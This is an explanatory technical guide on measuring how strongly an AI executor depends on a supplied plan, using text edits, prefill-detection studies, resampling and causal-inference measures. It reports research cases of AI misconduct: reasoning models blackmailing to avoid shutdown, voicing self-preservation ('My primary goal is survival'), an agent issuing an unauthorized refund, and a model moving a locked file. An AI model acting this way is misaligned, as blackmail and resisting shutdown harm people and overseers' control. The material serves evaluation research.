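Macar and colleagues also checked the 128 characters after each insertion for an immediate reaction. The table gives the percentages for the blackmail scenario.

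| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. Most of the difference is in how often it acknowledged the new sentence without changing course, and the share of changes in direction differs by less than 3 points. If handwritten sentences redirected the next line or two about 65% of the time but barely affected the final decision, the model must often have returned to its earlier course. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, but the table has no row for reasoning with nothing inserted. Checking only the text right after an edit could therefore make an odd edit look almost as effective as a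 natural one.

Resampled sentences also don't always work better than handwritten ones. On math problems, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2% of cases and resampled ones in 32.3%, the reverse of the blackmail result. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in math depend less on context. A tester can't assume that an off-policy edit will always have too little effect.

### Whether resampling selects for something else

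Resampled sentences may differ from handwritten ones in more than naturalness. The researchers chose the resampled sentences by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, but sentences with similar embeddings can still propose different things. Two examples of sentences expressing a pause are "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess" and "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." Judging by the order of the examples, the first is resampled and the second handwritten. Only the first gives the assistant something to do, which is to send a different email. If resampled sentences were often more specific in this way, they would probably have larger effects even if both kinds read equally naturally.

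A person who expresses doubt unprompted may already have been wavering, so the doubt might not be what changed their mind. This is much less of a concern with a language model, which has the same distribution of continuations for identical text whether it or a researcher wrote the last sentence. Any selection effect must therefore come from the words themselves, which the tester can read.

Sentences from the same model's other runs have the right style but come from a different context, and they did no better than the handwritten ones. Style alone is evidently not enough, and the sentence also has to fit the point where it appears. It could fit because it reads naturally there or because it addresses the matter at hand, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A follow-up could reword the resampled sentences by hand while keeping their specific proposals. If the effects survived, content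 would be the better explanation.

Macar and colleagues also had an agent write sentences using the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had weaker effects than the resampled ones, so a high likelihood doesn't make an edit equivalent to something the model wrote in context.

### What models notice in their own text

If odd edits fail because models recognize them as foreign, models should sometimes be able to point them out. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with prefills, which are pieces of text that a developer places in the model's own turn as if the model had written them. They asked models to choose between everyday options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and measured two things:

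- **Detection**: whether the model, when asked afterwards, answered that some of its text was not its own.
- **Resistance**: whether its final answer went against the inserted text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of inserted reasoning, 35% of inserted openings to an answer and 9% of inserted earlier replies. It never mistook its own text for inserted text. These detection rates are probably underestimates, because the model had to answer immediately. Under the most effective form of questioning, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning.

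Opus 4.5 had written these prefills itself, on instructions to argue for a given option. An edit can be off-policy even when the right model writes it, since the model may write differently when asked to argue a case. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its own genuine responses to imitate, detection fell to 6%, 0% and 0%, while resistance fell by less.

Detection and resistance depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the prefills without changing their arguments, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by more for two other Claude models, but did not rise for Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's usual preference. Text that opposed it multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 across the eight models.

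Making an edited refund plan read naturally should reduce the chance that the executor treats it as foreign. The executor may still ship a replacement because that is its default, and the tester wants to know whether the plan can override that default. A return to the default is no evidence that the executor noticed the edit. When earlier replies were inserted, Opus 4.5 resisted them without detecting them in 28% of cases, and detected them but went along with them in only 4%.

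Models also rarely mention an edit without being asked. In a separate test with altered conversations, Wang and colleagues told 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked that an earlier reply was not theirs, and they rarely did.

The kind of edit also matters, since removing or rewording a plan step may be harder to spot than adding something unrelated. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the reasoning of four open models. The models detected the changes no better than chance without a warning, and only modestly better than chance when warned that their reasoning might have been altered. When told what kind of change had been made and asked where it was, they found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time.

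#### Disruption without an explanation

An edit can disrupt a model even if the model never identifies the edit. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions. Software replaced each "the" a model wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text.

In all 19 models, the text that followed a swapped word was less predictable than text in an unaltered answer. Surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token, rose by 0.06 to 0.54 on average, which corresponds to a fall of about 6 to 42% in the typical probability of a token. Depending on the model, 62 to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substituted word, and 1 to 46% contained a comment on it. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been substituted.

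When the models commented on the odd word, they usually gave an innocent but false explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. After a swap put "Rowboat" at the end of an answer, Qwen2.5-72B apologized and wrote that it had meant "That's all!" gpt-oss-20B, which had the largest rise in surprisal, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies.

Repeatedly inserting nonsense is much cruder than editing a plan, and Cetoli tested no models above 72 billion parameters, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a plan edit would disrupt a current executor. They are still good evidence that a run may have been disrupted even if the executor didn't complain.

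### A plan that someone else wrote

These experiments altered text in the model's own turn, but an approved plan usually reaches the executor in its instructions or in a message from someone else. An edit to such a plan therefore only has to look like the planner's work, not match the executor's style. If a supervisor writes terse plans, the edited step should be terse, even if the executor would have written three sentences.

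This makes a natural edit easier to write, but the executor could still detect it. Napa and colleagues found that their models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, and concluded that the models were detecting general abnormalities. If so, an irrelevant step or a contradiction would stand out in a supplied plan too. A planner's style can also be recognizable within a conversation, for example if the supervisor has already sent the executor several plans.

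The distinction disappears when the executor writes its own plan, as the household agents in Mehta and Datta's experiments did. If the tester edits that plan in place, the executor reads altered text in its own turn, and the findings on prefills apply directly. The tester could instead put both versions of the plan in a message from the supervisor, but the executor may give a supervisor's plan more authority than its own, so this would test a slightly different kind of dependence.

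### Putting both plans through the same process

Even a natural edit can mislead if the tester processes only one of the two plans. Mehta and Datta found a clear example while comparing hidden states with and without a plan in the agent's history. They removed all earlier reasoning blocks only from the history without the plan, so that the agent's own reasoning would not carry the plan into it.

The two histories had a contrast of 0.0199 at layer 32 before the agent had made any plan. This contrast should have been zero, and it came entirely from removing the reasoning from only one history. In five other pairs, where the reasoning seems to have been removed from both histories, the contrast before the plan was zero.

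The one-sided edit alone had produced an error about two-thirds as large as the contrast they were trying to measure, which averaged 0.0309 across the five pairs at the second action after the plan. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate runs, and the program that collected the five pairs no longer exists.

A tester would make the same mistake by comparing a supervisor's original plan with a refund plan that a model had entirely rewritten. The rewritten plan might have longer sentences or different numbering, and the executor could respond to those differences. The tester should have the model rewrite both plans, using the same instructions except for the intended change. The original can then serve as a paraphrase control for its rewritten version.

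Software can introduce a difference that the tester never sees. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the evaluation software added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The tags were visible only in the raw requests to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that it had not written the messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags. The tester should therefore compare both the plans and the full requests that the executor receives under each plan.

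### A checklist for natural edits

For the damaged kettle, the tester can make these checks:

1. Have the planner regenerate the plan under a changed constraint. Tell it that the shop has no replacement kettles, and let it write the refund plan. For the comparison plan, tell it that kettles are in stock.
2. Repair later steps that refer to the edited one. If step 5 tells the customer when the new kettle will arrive, change it to when the refund will arrive.
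3. Compare likelihoods. Check that the planner is about as likely to write "refund the purchase" when there is no stock as "issue a replacement" when there is.
4. Include a natural edit with the same meaning. If the main test uses a handwritten refund step, run the planner's own version as well, such as "process a full refund for the kettle".
5. Read the executor's comments for suspicion. One run might contain the remark "step 4 doesn't match the rest of the plan, so I'll treat it as a typo".

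Changing a constraint lets the planner write as it normally would, so it is better than asking for a faulty plan or telling the planner to argue for refunds. But the planner may add "since kettles are out of stock" to the plan, which gives the executor a new fact as well as a new instruction. Testers should discard such plans under a rule fixed in advance and report how many they discarded.

For the third check, let c be the planner's prompt, including the constraint, and w₁ to wₙ the tokens of the plan. The average log-likelihood of the tokens in the edited step, from position i to position j, is:

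ℓ = (1/(j − i + 1)) × Σₜ log p(wₜ | c, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summing over t = i, …, j

Averaging the score over the whole plan could hide one strange line. The tester should also score the step after the edit, where an unrepaired reference would show up. If the replacement step scores −0.9 and the refund step −1.0, the two are about equally natural. If the refund step scored −2.3 instead, that would be a reason to rewrite it. These scores are only a screen, given how the likelihood-guided sentences performed in the blackmail scenario.

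The fourth check becomes more informative if the tester also writes an odd version of the original step. With "REPLACE KETTLE NOW" and "REFUND CUSTOMER NOW", the tester has both meanings in both styles and can calculate D separately for each style. If D is 69 points for the natural pair and 16 for the odd pair, the executor follows natural plans and largely disregards odd ones. If the capitalized replacement step also causes many tool errors, the style is disrupting the run regardless of what the step asks for.

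Runs with suspicious comments should stay in the main analysis, as runs with tool errors do. The tester can report their number and check whether they account for the result. A low number of such comments is only weak evidence that the edit went unnoticed, so the tester can also ask the executor whether anything in the plan looked altered. The tester should ask only after recording the outcome, because asking or warning beforehand would change the behavior under test. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 that some of its text might not be its own, its resistance to inserted text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. The tester should also ask in the runs with the original plan, because a high rate of suspicion means little without that comparison. Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful programming runs when Wang and colleagues asked about them.

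## Measuring one step's effect by resampling

Resampling can supply natural-sounding edits and can also measure how much a single step contributes to the outcome. A supervisor could use this measurement to decide which lines of a plan to read most carefully.

Even without chance variation, a single edited run is poor evidence about a step's effect, because the result depends on which replacement the tester chose. The executor may behave quite differently if "read the warranty record" is replaced with "ask for a photo of the damage" than if it is replaced with "check the stock of kettles". Resampling avoids this arbitrary choice by drawing many replacements from the model that wrote the step and averaging the results.

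### Regenerating from the step onwards

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the method for models' own reasoning. To measure the effect of step i:

1. Keep the text up to and including step i. Regenerate everything after it many times and record the outcomes.
2. Cut the text just before step i and regenerate from there equally often, so that the model writes a new step i as well as everything after it.
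3. From the second set, keep only the runs in which the new step i differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the two distributions of outcomes.

A model asked to rewrite a step often gives the same instruction again, so the tester has to filter out those runs. Suppose a model planner rewrites step 4 of the shop's plan 100 times, and 70 of the new versions still call for a replacement. The executor ships a replacement in 90% of runs with the original step and in 9 of the 30 runs (30%) with a different one, so the step's effect is 60 percentage points. If the tester kept the 70 unchanged versions, the replacement rate would be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%, and the measured effect would be only 18 points.

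Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, derive the general relation. If π is the probability that the author writes the same step again, then:

filtered difference = unfiltered difference / (1 − π)

Here that is 18 / 0.3 = 60 points. Du and colleagues used the unfiltered difference in their experiments because it is hard to decide when two steps count as the same.

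Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard math problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers regenerated the text 100 times at each sentence. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. Many calculations follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, so resampling attributes their effect to the plan.

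One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially heads towards 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the accuracy of the regenerated solutions rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal this rise, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

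Planning sentences may matter less in other models. Du and colleagues found that in correct solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the most likely to make a clear difference.

### Scoring the difference

Macar and colleagues use the same score as Bogdan and colleagues, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

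Sᵢ is the original step, and A is the outcome of runs that keep it. A′ is the outcome of runs regenerated without it, and Tᵢ is the new step in those runs. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only runs in which the new step differs in meaning from the original. For two distributions p and q, D_KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] over all outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

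Suppose the executor takes an action in 90% of runs with the step and 60% without it. Then:

KL(0.6 ‖ 0.9) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats

A nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural. The signed difference in probability is 0.9 − 0.6, or 30 percentage points, and is easier to read for most purposes. The KL divergence doesn't show whether a step raised or lowered the probability of an action, so a rise from 30% to 50% and a fall from 70% to 50% both score 0.08. It can also give different scores to equal differences in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 90% scores 0.31, while a rise from 35% to 65% scores 0.19.

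Du and colleagues add that the KL divergence grows when probability moves between outcomes irrelevant to the question. In the shop, a step could get a high score because the executor asks more questions and makes fewer tool errors, even if the replacement rate stays the same.

Small samples create two further problems. If an outcome occurs without the step but never with it, the estimated divergence is infinite unless the tester adjusts the counts. Chance also pushes the estimate upwards, because divergence can't be negative. With two outcomes, 100 runs with the step and 100 without, the estimated divergence for a step with no effect averages about 0.01, whereas the signed difference averages zero.

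The KL divergence can cover several outcomes in one number, but for a yes-or-no decision, Macar and colleagues themselves used the signed difference. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates and measured how much each kind of sentence in its reasoning changed the probability of a yes. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had settled the decision.

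### Removed ideas that come back

An executor may return to an idea after the tester removes it. If the tester removes "I'll send a replacement" from the executor's reasoning, the executor may write "a new kettle would be best" three sentences later. The outcome then stays the same even if the idea was essential.

Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. After removing a sentence, they regenerate the text and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the two are similar enough, they add one to the score and regenerate from there. They stop when nothing similar appears, so the score is the number of times in a row that the idea reappears.

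They also define a stricter importance measure, which uses only runs where the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

They tested both measures in the blackmail scenario, where an email assistant faces shutdown. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

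The different kinds of sentence scored fairly similarly on the ordinary importance measure, but sentences that formed a plan stood out on the stricter one. They were harder to remove, but removing them had larger effects. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four resamplings. Their stricter importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which for a binary outcome with a base rate between 50 and 90% would be a change of roughly 1 to 4 percentage points.

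Those scores are below the 0.01 that chance alone would typically produce with 100 runs on each side. Either the outcome hardly varied in many of these cases, or the researchers pooled or adjusted their counts. Either way, there is no sign that the self-preservation sentences had much effect. This is more convincing because a plan that emphasized survival was labeled self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score.

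Macar and colleagues don't claim to show that self-preservation plays no part in the blackmail. Deleting a sentence about survival doesn't remove the threat, because the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt. Similarly, an executor's comment that it is "following the plan" could have no effect of its own even if the executor depends completely on the plan in its prompt.

### Resampling the planner or the executor

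For an executor with an approved plan, the tester can resample either of two texts.

| | Planner's step | Executor's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The task and the earlier plan steps | The task, the whole plan and the run so far |
| Changes | The step, the later plan steps and the run | One thought or action and the rest of the run |
| Measures | The effect of the planner's choice at that step | The effect of the executor's choice at that moment |

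Resampling the planner's step tests whether the executor depends on the plan. The 2026 survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a closely related method, C3, for groups of cooperating agents. C3 fixes the history before one agent's message, samples alternative messages from that agent, and compares how well the group then does. With a planner and an executor as the two agents, this would amount to resampling the plan.

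As with corrupted steps, the tester has to decide whether to keep the later plan steps unchanged. If the planner rewrites them, the measured effect includes the step's influence on the rest of the plan.

When a person wrote the plan, the tester needs a model to write the alternative versions of a step, since a person is unlikely to write a hundred versions of step 4. The measured effect then depends on which alternatives that model tends to write. Even with the same executor and original plan, a model that usually writes a refund instead would give a different result from one that usually writes a discount.

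Resampling the executor's text measures the effect of that text, not the effect of the plan. Suppose the plan calls for a replacement and the executor writes "the plan says to replace the kettle". If the tester regenerates that sentence, it will probably return in some form every time and the outcome will stay the same, because the plan already calls for the replacement. The executor's text can therefore have a small effect even when the executor depends strongly on the plan, and a large effect may mean that the plan left the decision open. The blackmail and math experiments resampled the model's own text, so they don't test dependence on a supplied plan.

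For approved plans, the tester should change the stricter importance measure so that it requires the removed idea to stay out of the rewritten plan but keeps runs in which the executor comes up with that idea independently. If step 4 no longer mentions a replacement but the executor thinks of one itself, that is default behavior, and the supervisor needs to know about it.

#### Choosing what to compare with

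*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples the steps of a tool-using agent, for example one that has issued a refund it shouldn't have. The software keeps the run up to a chosen step, resamples that step from the same model and lets the agent continue. It then compares the rate of bad outcomes in the new runs with the outcome of the original run.

Shah points out that an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter in this comparison. Redrawing it also redraws every later step, so the refund may disappear because a later decision turned out differently. Shah proposes attributing the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference. In a small simulation with a known cause, this rule identified the right step.

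Bogdan and colleagues' procedure deals with the problem more directly. The model regenerates the later steps in both sets of runs, so if a step is irrelevant, the two sets will differ only by chance. A tester should likewise compare resampled runs with fresh runs that keep the original step, rather than with the single run that prompted the investigation.

### The number of runs for an eight-step plan

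Suppose a plan has eight steps and the tester wants 100 runs with each step and 100 without it. Testing every step separately would take 8 × 2 × 100 = 1,600 executor runs. But runs that keep steps 1 to 3 and regenerate the rest can be used both as the runs with step 3 and, before filtering, as the runs without step 4. The tester therefore needs only 100 runs for each number of steps kept, from zero to eight, which makes 9 × 100 = 900 runs.

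Filtering increases the number of runs needed. If only 30% of regenerated steps differ in meaning from the original, each set contains 30 usable runs without the step. The tester can have the planner write extra versions and discard those with the same meaning before running the executor, which usually takes the most compute. Adding 70 runs for each of the eight steps brings the total to 900 + 560 = 1,460.

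Even 100 runs on each side are enough only for large effects, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points when the action occurs roughly half the time. Du and colleagues calculate that 50 runs per side can detect a difference of 28 points, and that detecting 10 points takes about 392. For the eight-step plan, 392 runs per set comes to about 3,500 runs for a single task, before filtering. Eight tests at the 5% level would also have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent.

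Du and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by pooling neighboring positions where the outcome stays roughly constant. This works well for reasoning with hundreds of steps, but an eight-step plan has only nine positions to pool.

Another way to save runs is to skip steps that come after the decision. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before their reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Bogdan and colleagues likewise ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. A tester could start with the sets that keep zero, four and eight steps, then focus on the half of the plan where the outcome changes. However, the tester could miss two steps in the same half whose effects cancel out.

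Macar and colleagues took a third approach in the résumé experiment. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each résumé and version of the candidate's name, resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. For one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the probability of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. A shop with hundreds of plans could estimate the average effect of warranty checks in the same way, but it wouldn't learn whether the check mattered in a particular plan.

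Evidence so far suggests that model judges are poor at picking out the important steps, though they would need much less computation than resampling. In one geometry solution, Du and colleagues found two sentences that raised the possibility of a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Across their main set of problems, the best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges that look for mistakes don't solve the problem either, since *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) notes that annotators may consistently call a step defective even though it has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

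### Where resampling can mislead

#### Deciding when an idea has gone

Both teams measured similarity by comparing embeddings and set the threshold at the median. In *Thought Anchors*, this was the median similarity between the original sentences and their resampled replacements, about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. About half of the replacements therefore counted as different, no matter how much or how little they had changed.

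Embeddings are especially risky for plan steps. "Issue a replacement for the kettle" and "issue a refund for the kettle" share most of their words, so the filter could treat them as the same and discard the most informative runs. A tester would do better to sort the new steps by the action they call for and have a person check a sample. A tester who uses a similarity threshold should repeat the analysis with a higher and a lower one.

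#### Selecting runs by their outcome

Keeping only runs where an idea never returns can make a step appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose step 4 has no influence, and the executor ships a replacement in 60 of 100 runs and issues a refund in the other 40, whether or not the plan contains the step. An executor that ships a replacement will usually write about it first, so suppose the idea returns in 50 of the 60 replacement runs and 10 of the 40 refund runs. The filter then leaves 10 replacements and 30 refunds, and removing the step appears to lower the replacement rate from 60% to 25%.

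This could explain part of the blackmail result. A model that sends a threat has usually planned it in writing, so removing every sentence like "threaten to expose the affair" nearly removes the blackmail itself, whereas a model can easily send the same threat without writing that it wants to survive. The stricter measure may therefore exaggerate how much plans matter compared with self-preservation. Reporting the results before filtering, after the first filter and after the stricter one would show how much of the effect comes from selection.

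#### Steps with no alternatives and rare outcomes

Resampling can't measure the effect of a step that the planner always writes. If every version of the shop's plan begins by verifying the customer's identity, no runs remain after filtering out those that keep the step. The tester has to delete or swap such a step by hand. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates also become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

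Effects on rare actions are also hard to measure. If the executor issues an unauthorized refund in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 760 runs in each condition. Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing cases where the outcome is common or uncertain, as with the math problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, but the results may not hold for ordinary runs.

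#### Steps that work together

Resampling one step at a time can also miss steps that matter only in combination. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing single reasoning steps revealed little. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because the model could still recover the right answer from the other steps. A plan may be redundant in the same way if step 3 mentions an active warranty and step 4 asks for a replacement, since either step might be enough to get the kettle shipped.

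## Inferring necessity and sufficiency when several causes agree

Causes outside the plan can also make parts of it redundant. The plan's instruction to issue a replacement, the executor's habit of replacing damaged goods, and a complaint that ends "please send a new one" may each be enough to make the executor ship the kettle. The executor would then ship it even without the plan, so a tester who only removed the plan might conclude that it had no effect.

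That conclusion relies on the but-for test, which lawyers use to decide what caused an injury. Under this test, a condition is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) explain how the test fails when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would have destroyed the house, so the test implies that neither was a cause.

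The merged fires are a case of overdetermination, in which several causes operate at once and each is sufficient on its own. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup can, as when the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. A shop's returns policy is such a backup if an executor takes the remedy directly from step 4 of its plan but, without a plan, would look up the policy and choose the same remedy.

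Wright and Puppe count preemption as overdetermination, while *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats the two as separate patterns. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, notes that the exact meaning of both terms tends to be elusive. The distinction is useful for plan tests because removing the plan has no effect on the action in either case, but the executor reaches the action by a different route only in preemption.

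### Causes that were not necessary

Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a test that can handle both cases. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. The set must consist of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome. (According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Hart and Honoré had already developed a largely identical test.)

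For the merged fires, the first fire, the fuel in its path, the wind direction and the lack of rain form a set that is enough to destroy the house without the second fire. The set is not enough without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause. But if the first fire had burned the house down before the second arrived, no complete set would include the second fire, because there would have been no house left for it to burn.

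By this test, the plan helped cause the shipment if the instruction, the complaint and a working replacement tool were enough to produce it without the executor's habit. A tester can't determine this from runs in which the plan and the habit agree, and can't delete a habit from a model. The tester needs runs in which the habit is weak or favors a different action.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a more formal definition. They describe a situation with variables and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Slightly simplified, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

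1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. The other variables have some possible setting under which changing X would have changed the outcome. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still happen under all or part of that setting, even after any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

In their example of preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Her throw is a cause because, if Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if she does. Billy's throw fails the second condition. If Suzy didn't throw, the bottle would break only if he did, but in reality his rock never hit the intact bottle, and restoring that fact leaves the bottle whole even if he throws.

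This result depends on including a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. With variables only for the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable and both throws count as causes. Likewise, a tester who wants to show that the plan preempted a backup needs something in the log that differs between the two routes. For example, if the executor looks up the returns policy in nearly every run without a plan but never in runs with one, the lookup didn't produce the replacements in the runs with the plan.

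In one of Li and colleagues' retail tasks, Luna opened the same order under plan A and with no plan. It retrieved the customer's profile first in both runs with the plan, but skipped it in the run without one. The plan seems to have changed the steps Luna took without changing the measured choice, although three runs are too few to establish this.

Describing the outcome in more detail can make the plan necessary for the outcome as described, without showing that the action itself depended on the plan. Suppose step 4 reads "issue a replacement, reference K27", and the tester counts only replacements that carry the reference. Removing the plan would then eliminate the outcome, but this shows only that the reference came from the plan. Wright and Puppe criticize the same method in law, where describing the injury as destruction "by two fires" makes both fires necessary by definition.

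### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

An executor's actions vary between runs, so a tester can also ask how often the plan was necessary or sufficient. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) use three measures that Pearl had defined earlier. Let x mean that the executor received the plan, x′ that it received the comparison input, and y that it took the action.

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** among runs with the plan in which the executor took the action, the probability that it would not have done so under the comparison.
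- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** among comparison runs in which the executor did not take the action, the probability that it would have done so with the plan.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):** among all runs, the probability that the executor would take the action with the plan and not under the comparison.

Nobody can observe the same run under both inputs, so an experiment usually can't determine these probabilities exactly. It can limit their range. Let P(y under x) be the measured rate of the action with the plan, and P(y under x′) the rate under the comparison. Then:

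max(0, P(y under x) − P(y under x′)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y under x), 1 − P(y under x′))

If the tester assigns the inputs at random, PN equals PNS divided by P(y under x), and PS equals PNS divided by 1 − P(y under x′).

Luna's rates for opening record A first in the retail tasks (90.89% under plan A, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% under plan B) give plan A two sets of bounds:

| Plan A compared with | PNS | PN | PS |
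|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.060–0.151 | 0.066–0.166 | 0.397–1 |
| Plan B | 0.906–0.909 | 0.997–1 | 0.909–0.911 |

Both rows are right because the first compares Luna's behavior under plan A with what it would have done without a plan, and the second with what it would have done under plan B, which put B first. Among the runs that opened A under plan A, at most about 17% would have gone differently without a plan, but at least 99.7% would have gone differently under plan B. Halpern and Pearl make a similar distinction with statements such as "Susan's running rather than walking to music class caused her fall". A claim that the plan caused an action is likewise incomplete until the tester names the alternative.

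The narrow range for plan B, 0.906 to 0.909, can give a false impression of precision because the bounds treat rates measured on 96 tasks as exact. Li and colleagues' 95% interval for the effect of switching plans is far wider, from 82.7 to 97.5 points.

The tester can also combine all three inputs. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the bounds to causes with more than two values, but a simple overlap argument is enough here. Luna did not open A in 99.74% of runs under plan B. It would therefore open A under plan A and with no plan, but not under plan B, in at least 90.89 + 84.90 + 99.74 − 200 = 75.5% of runs, and at most 84.9%. In those runs, Luna would have opened A without plan A, but plan B would have changed its choice.

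### Why averages can't identify the run

Runs fall into four kinds, depending on what the executor would do with plan A and with no plan. Luna's results fit very different mixtures of these kinds. The table shows the two extreme mixtures, as percentages of runs.

| What the executor would do | Plan A never prevents it from opening A | Plan A prevents it as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Open A either way | 84.9 | 75.8 |
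| Open A only with plan A | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| Open A only with no plan | 0 | 9.1 |
| Open something else either way | 9.1 | 0 |

Both columns add up to 90.9% with the plan and 84.9% without it, so choosing between them requires an assumption. The first column assumes what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that the plan never stops an executor from opening record A if it would have opened A without the plan. This is plausible for most runs but not guaranteed, because the plans also included preparation steps, and an executor could occasionally make an error in one of them and never reach record A.

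Even if monotonicity holds, the tester can't identify which runs needed the plan. For every 1,000 runs with plan A, about 909 would open A. About 60 of those would not have opened A without the plan, but their recorded choice is the same as in the other 849. If a supervisor picks one of the 909 at random, the probability that the plan was necessary in that run is about 6.6%.

It isn't entirely clear what a particular run "would have" done. Tian and Pearl's definitions assume that the facts behind each case are fixed but unknown, such as a patient's genes. For an executor, those facts include the random numbers that determine its choice of words. If the tester treats the run without a plan as an independent draw, and every task has Luna's average rates, then PNS is 0.909 × 0.151, or about 0.137. Matching the random choices so that the two runs agree as often as possible lowers PNS to 0.060.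 Both values fall within the bounds, and the experimental results can't distinguish between them.

If an action never happens without the cause, average rates can show that the cause was necessary in each run where the action happened. The same bounds apply to a model's own reasoning, as in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with log files. Qwen3-8B moved a locked file in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for an unlocked file, and in none when it used its own reasoning. Taken at face value, these counts make the probability of necessity (PN) equal to 1, so the swapped reasoning was necessary in all 43 cases. But zero out of 114 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%, which would lower PN to about 0.93.

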